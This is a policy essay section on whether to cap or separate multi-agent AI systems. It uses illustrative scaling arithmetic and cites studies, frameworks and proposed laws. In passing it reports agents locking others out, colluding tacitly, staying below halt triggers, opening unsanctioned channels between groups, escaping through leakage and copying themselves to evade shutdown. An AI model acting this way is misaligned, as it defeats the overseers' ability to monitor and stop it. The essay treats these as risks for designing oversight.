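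Anthropic always used three agents, so these results don't show how conflict grows with the size of the group. With more agents, the number of possible disputes could rise as fast as the number of pairs. A truce could also become harder to reach, because every agent has to agree to it. But one agent with enough access can end a conflict without the others' agreement by locking them all out.

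## Would limiting the number or the connection of agents help?

A limit on the number of agents makes most sense if harm grows faster than benefit. As an illustration, suppose that a group's benefit is N^0.8 and its harm is 0.01N^1.3, in the same units. These numbers don't come from any real group. The net benefit is

N^0.8 − 0.01N^1.3

The net benefit peaks at about 3,800 agents and reaches zero at 10,000. A cap near the peak needn't be exact, because with 2,000 or 6,000 agents it is still about 85 per cent of its maximum. But the position of the peak depends heavily on the exponents.

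| Exponent of harm | Net benefit peaks at | Net benefit reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 36,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
| 1.3 | about 3,800 agents | 10,000 agents |
| 1.4 | about 850 agents | about 2,150 agents |

When a test covers only one to eight agents, modest counting errors can shift the estimated growth exponent by about 0.1. A regulator therefore can't use such a test to decide whether to set a cap at 850 agents or 36,000.

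If benefit and harm grow with the same exponent, their ratio is the same at every group size. Net benefit is then either positive at every size or negative at every size, and no intermediate size maximizes it. If benefit grows faster than harm, a cap can do damage by keeping groups too small for the benefit to exceed the harm. For example, if benefit is 0.01N^1.3 and harm is N^0.8, every group below 10,000 agents does more harm than good, and the net loss is greatest at about 3,800 agents.

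Developers may also prefer larger groups than are best for everyone. In the first example, a developer that receives all the benefit but bears only half the harm would gain most by running about 15,000 agents, even though total harm would then exceed total benefit. Charging the developer for the other half of the harm would reduce its preferred size to 3,800. The regulator would have to estimate the harm, but it wouldn't have to choose a number of agents.

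### Splitting a group

A rule could instead allow 1,000 agents but require the developer to split them into ten isolated groups of 100. If a single group produces cN^β, then m equal groups together produce

m × c(N/m)^β = m^(1−β) × cN^β

| β | Total from ten groups, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 158% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.15 | 71% |
| 1.3 | 50% |
| 2 | 10% |

Splitting the group halves a harm with an exponent of 1.3, but also cuts a benefit with an exponent of 1.15 by about 29 per cent. The split is worthwhile only if the harm was originally more than about 59 per cent as large as the benefit.

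Medium-sized groups may be best. Suppose a group of N agents produces a benefit of N^1.15 and a harm of 0.2N^1.3. The net benefit per agent is 0.80 if all agents work alone, 1.25 in groups of about 450, and 0.81 in a single group of 10,000. If the benefit instead grows more slowly than the number of agents, as code output did in the Avalon-M1 teams, the formula gives the highest net benefit per agent when every agent works alone. But it doesn't account for deadlines or tasks that one agent can't finish.

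Splitting agents into separate groups doesn't reduce harms that grow linearly with the number of agents. If each agent wrongly deletes one file a month, 1,000 agents delete 1,000 files a month however the developer groups them. Splitting also doesn't reduce errors that agents share because they have the same weights. If there were ten groups, all ten would make the same error, and someone who saw them reach the same answer separately might mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

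The formula also adds up the groups' results as if none overlapped. Ten isolated groups may each find the same software flaw, so the number of distinct discoveries could fall by more than 29 per cent.

Complete isolation is often impractical. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests dividing agents into markets with firewalls between them. For example, an agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to call an agent that reads a database.

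A gateway that keeps errors from spreading among a few groups of agents may fail to do so among many. Suppose each group holding an error sends it once to every other group, and the gateway misses one in 20 of these messages. With ten groups, each affected group passes the error to an average of 0.45 others, so it usually dies out. With 50 groups, the average is 2.45, and the error can reach most of them. The error can keep spreading once there are more than 21 groups, because the average is then above one.

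### Comparing six kinds of limit

| Limit | Harm it could reduce | Harm it would miss | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on agents | Misconduct that needs one agent to start it | Errors from shared weights | Fewer sellers may collude more easily |
| Cap on links or messages | Error cascades and planned misconduct | Collusion through public prices | Agents see fewer corrections |
| Separate groups | Superlinear harms | Linear harms | Groups duplicate work |
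| Review points | Irreversible actions | Harm from many harmless-looking steps | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Model diversity | Shared errors and surges in demand | Misconduct by a single agent | Some mixtures of models raise prices |
| Automatic halts | Sudden cascades and overload | Slow or steady harms | Useful work and corrections stop too |

A cap on the number of agents suits a group that works for one owner better than a market of independent sellers, because sellers need the least patience to sustain tacit collusion when there are only two of them. But the owner could get around the cap by running fewer agents for longer, which would give them just as many opportunities to start misconduct.

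A developer or regulator could charge for messages instead of capping them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tiny taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on those economists have proposed to curb rapid financial trading. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. At one cent per request, that would have cost $24,000, or about $205 per accepted job. An agent that made ten requests would have paid ten cents.

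Tomašev and colleagues also propose a fee for adding redundant text to a shared database. An agent would pay a lot for an entry that was 95 per cent redundant and little for one that added new, verifiable information. This might slow the spread of an error that agents keep copying, but it would penalise an agent that had independently confirmed a fact. They acknowledge that some redundancy can be desirable.

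Larger groups of agents are harder for people to review. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can oversee perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that governments should outlaw large swarms. At 30 seconds per message, reading the 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would take 22,500 hours, or about 256 people working around the clock for the run's 88 hours. This would be expensive but possible. Reading all 130 billion output tokens in the same time would take roughly 74,000 people, which would not be possible.

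Reviewers can cover more agents if they examine only important actions. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule agents and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within seconds probably isn't checking it.

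Model diversity addresses a different problem. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that a market with millions of participants can behave like one with only a handful if they all think the same way. But diversity can leave some people with worse agents than others. He describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents traded items for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. Participants with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

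The idea of automatic halts comes from financial markets, where exchanges pause trading after sharp price movements. Baronchelli recalls the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a large automated selling programme interacted with high-frequency traders, and American markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Such spirals can happen with only two participants. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until one offered a biology textbook for more than $23 million. A cap on the number of agents would not have prevented this, but a halt triggered by rapid price changes could have.

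For agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose halts in stages, from slowing down particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking an unusual share of resources. Halts need to take effect quickly. If the number of agents holding an error doubles every minute, and a halt is triggered once 20 out of 1,000 hold it, the error reaches 40 agents if the halt takes effect one minute later, and up to 640 if it takes five minutes.

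Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed trigger, so the researchers recommend triggers that are hidden and change over time. Even these could miss tacit collusion if they respond only to sudden changes, because colluding sellers can keep prices high and steady.

### The order in which agents work

Groups with the same number of agents and links can produce very different results. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had groups of four agents assess 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents ran the same model but had different roles (regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate). They worked in a chain, where each agent read all the earlier decisions and the last agent made the final decision.

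The researchers tried all 24 orders. With a small model, changing the order alone moved the share of applications approved between 67 and more than 95 per cent. Approval was lowest with the risk manager first and highest with the data scientist first. Order also mattered for models with about 70 billion parameters, although the paper gives the range as 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another. A cap on agents or links would apply equally to all 24 chains, because they have the same number of each.

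In another arrangement, the four agents decided separately and a judge, also a language model, combined their decisions. Order then had no effect. But with the smallest model, the judge approved about 98 per cent of applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. The groups treated applicants from different backgrounds almost equally, but only because they approved nearly everyone.

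Bajaj and colleagues conclude that changing the topology replaces one failure with another. In their tests, however, a larger Llama model with a judge avoided both the effect of order and near-universal approval. It approved 75 per cent of applicants with low credit scores and 90 per cent of those with high scores. The trade-off may therefore depend on the model.

They want regulators to require developers of high-stakes systems to disclose how their agents interact and to show that results remain stable when the arrangement changes, but they don't propose a cap. Developers could test every order only for small groups, because four agents can be arranged in 24 orders and ten in about 3.6 million. For larger groups, developers would have to test a sample of orders.

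### Other proposals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors, including network effects, unequal information and difficulty making commitments. Limiting connections between agents acts most directly on network effects. But it could make unequal information worse, since agents with fewer contacts have fewer ways to learn what others know.

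Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that public records could reduce unequal information and that sanctions set in advance could help with commitments. In their experiment with two firms, a public set of rules listed the permitted behaviour and the penalties, one program looked for evidence of collusion in market results, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. This reduced collusion where a cap on the number of agents couldn't have helped, because removing one of the two firms would leave a monopoly.

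Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that many agents with limited abilities could together match human abilities across most tasks, which they call patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence). They suggest that a group's intelligence may increase with both the number of agents and the density of their interactions. If so, limiting either would restrict useful abilities as well as dangerous ones.

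Their closest proposal to a limit on numbers is a trigger based on how fast an agent creates new agents. The trigger could go off automatically, and overseers could then quarantine the agents involved and restrict their resources. But limiting the growth rate doesn't limit the total, because a group that grows by 1 per cent a day becomes about 38 times as large in a year.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that the degree of separation could vary by sector. Agents in higher-risk sectors, but not those in low-risk ones, might first have to pass tests in a sealed environment. This is more flexible than applying one cap to every use, but someone has to decide which sectors are risky.

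In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), published in Noema, Bariach and Law call for as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the behaviour of individual models. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that continue return with all the fish. Companies that kept to a voluntary limit on agents could similarly lose business to those that didn't.

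### Laws and standards

American politicians proposed several controls on AI agents and advanced AI in 2026. A bipartisan bill would create national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a call for federal guardrails and independent safety testing. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

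The strictest proposal is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until new safety rules were in place (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. If courts treated a group of agents as one system, the ban could apply to the group even if each agent were legal by itself.

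None of these proposals, as the news reports describe them, sets a maximum number of agents or links. The main recommendations in Singapore's framework don't either, and focus on what each agent may access and do. If the leading companies have internal limits, those limits must be high, since Anthropic has run 1,000 agents together and OpenAI about 10,000.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has also called for limits and controls, especially to address problems that arise when agents interact. It warns that these problems could affect international peace and security if agents work in high-stakes areas.

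### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of a cap is that some discoveries would be missed. A cap of 1,000 agents would have prevented OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, though not necessarily the proof. If the agents didn't need to communicate, ten isolated groups of 1,000 would have been as likely to succeed as one group of 10,000. The loss would be greater if success depended on combining partial results from many agents.

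Reducing the harm from each agent may also be better than reducing the number of agents. In the first example of this section, halving the harm at every size would raise the best size from about 3,800 agents to 15,000. A group that proves theorems without internet access could therefore reasonably be larger than one that handles payments. But even mathematical work can affect outsiders. Davenport notes that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its agents had used data from a researcher who was close to solving the same problem.

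A cap also requires a definition of an agent, and IMDA notes that there is no consensus on one. It adds that one agent can call another as a tool. So a company limited to 100 agents might run 100 and describe another 900 as tools. Regulators could instead limit total computation, which is easier to measure, but this would restrict one agent working for a long time as much as a large group.

Enforcement is harder still when agents belong to different firms. If 100 companies each run 1,000 agents that deal with one another, every company complies with a cap of 1,000 agents per company, but the whole group has 100,000. Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms.

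Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an identity that nobody can forge, linked to a legal owner. Regulators could then count agents by owner and trace interactions between companies. This would help only with agents that register, and companies or agents could still delete and recreate them. The researchers also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture a central control system and disable it or use it as a weapon.

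Agents may also find channels that nobody planned, as they did with the unsanctioned message board in the Hugging Face incident. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 agents into ten groups of 100, and each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way to contact other groups. Each group then has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one agent that finds a way, so about six of the ten groups would probably be able to contact others. If each agent's chance were 0.1 per cent, only about one group would.

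This makes it important to test the separation as well as specify it. Developers can look for unexpected contact between agents, remove shared storage that agents don't need and route outside access through monitored gateways. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge what they call the leakage problem: agents are useful largely because they can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so is also a possible escape route.

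All these limits depend on someone being able to stop the agents. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* argues that people could have ended the Hugging Face incident by switching off the computers the agents ran on, because the agents hadn't copied their weights elsewhere. Future agents might run in many places at once, with no single machine to switch off. A cap would then do little unless developers had prevented the agents from copying themselves.
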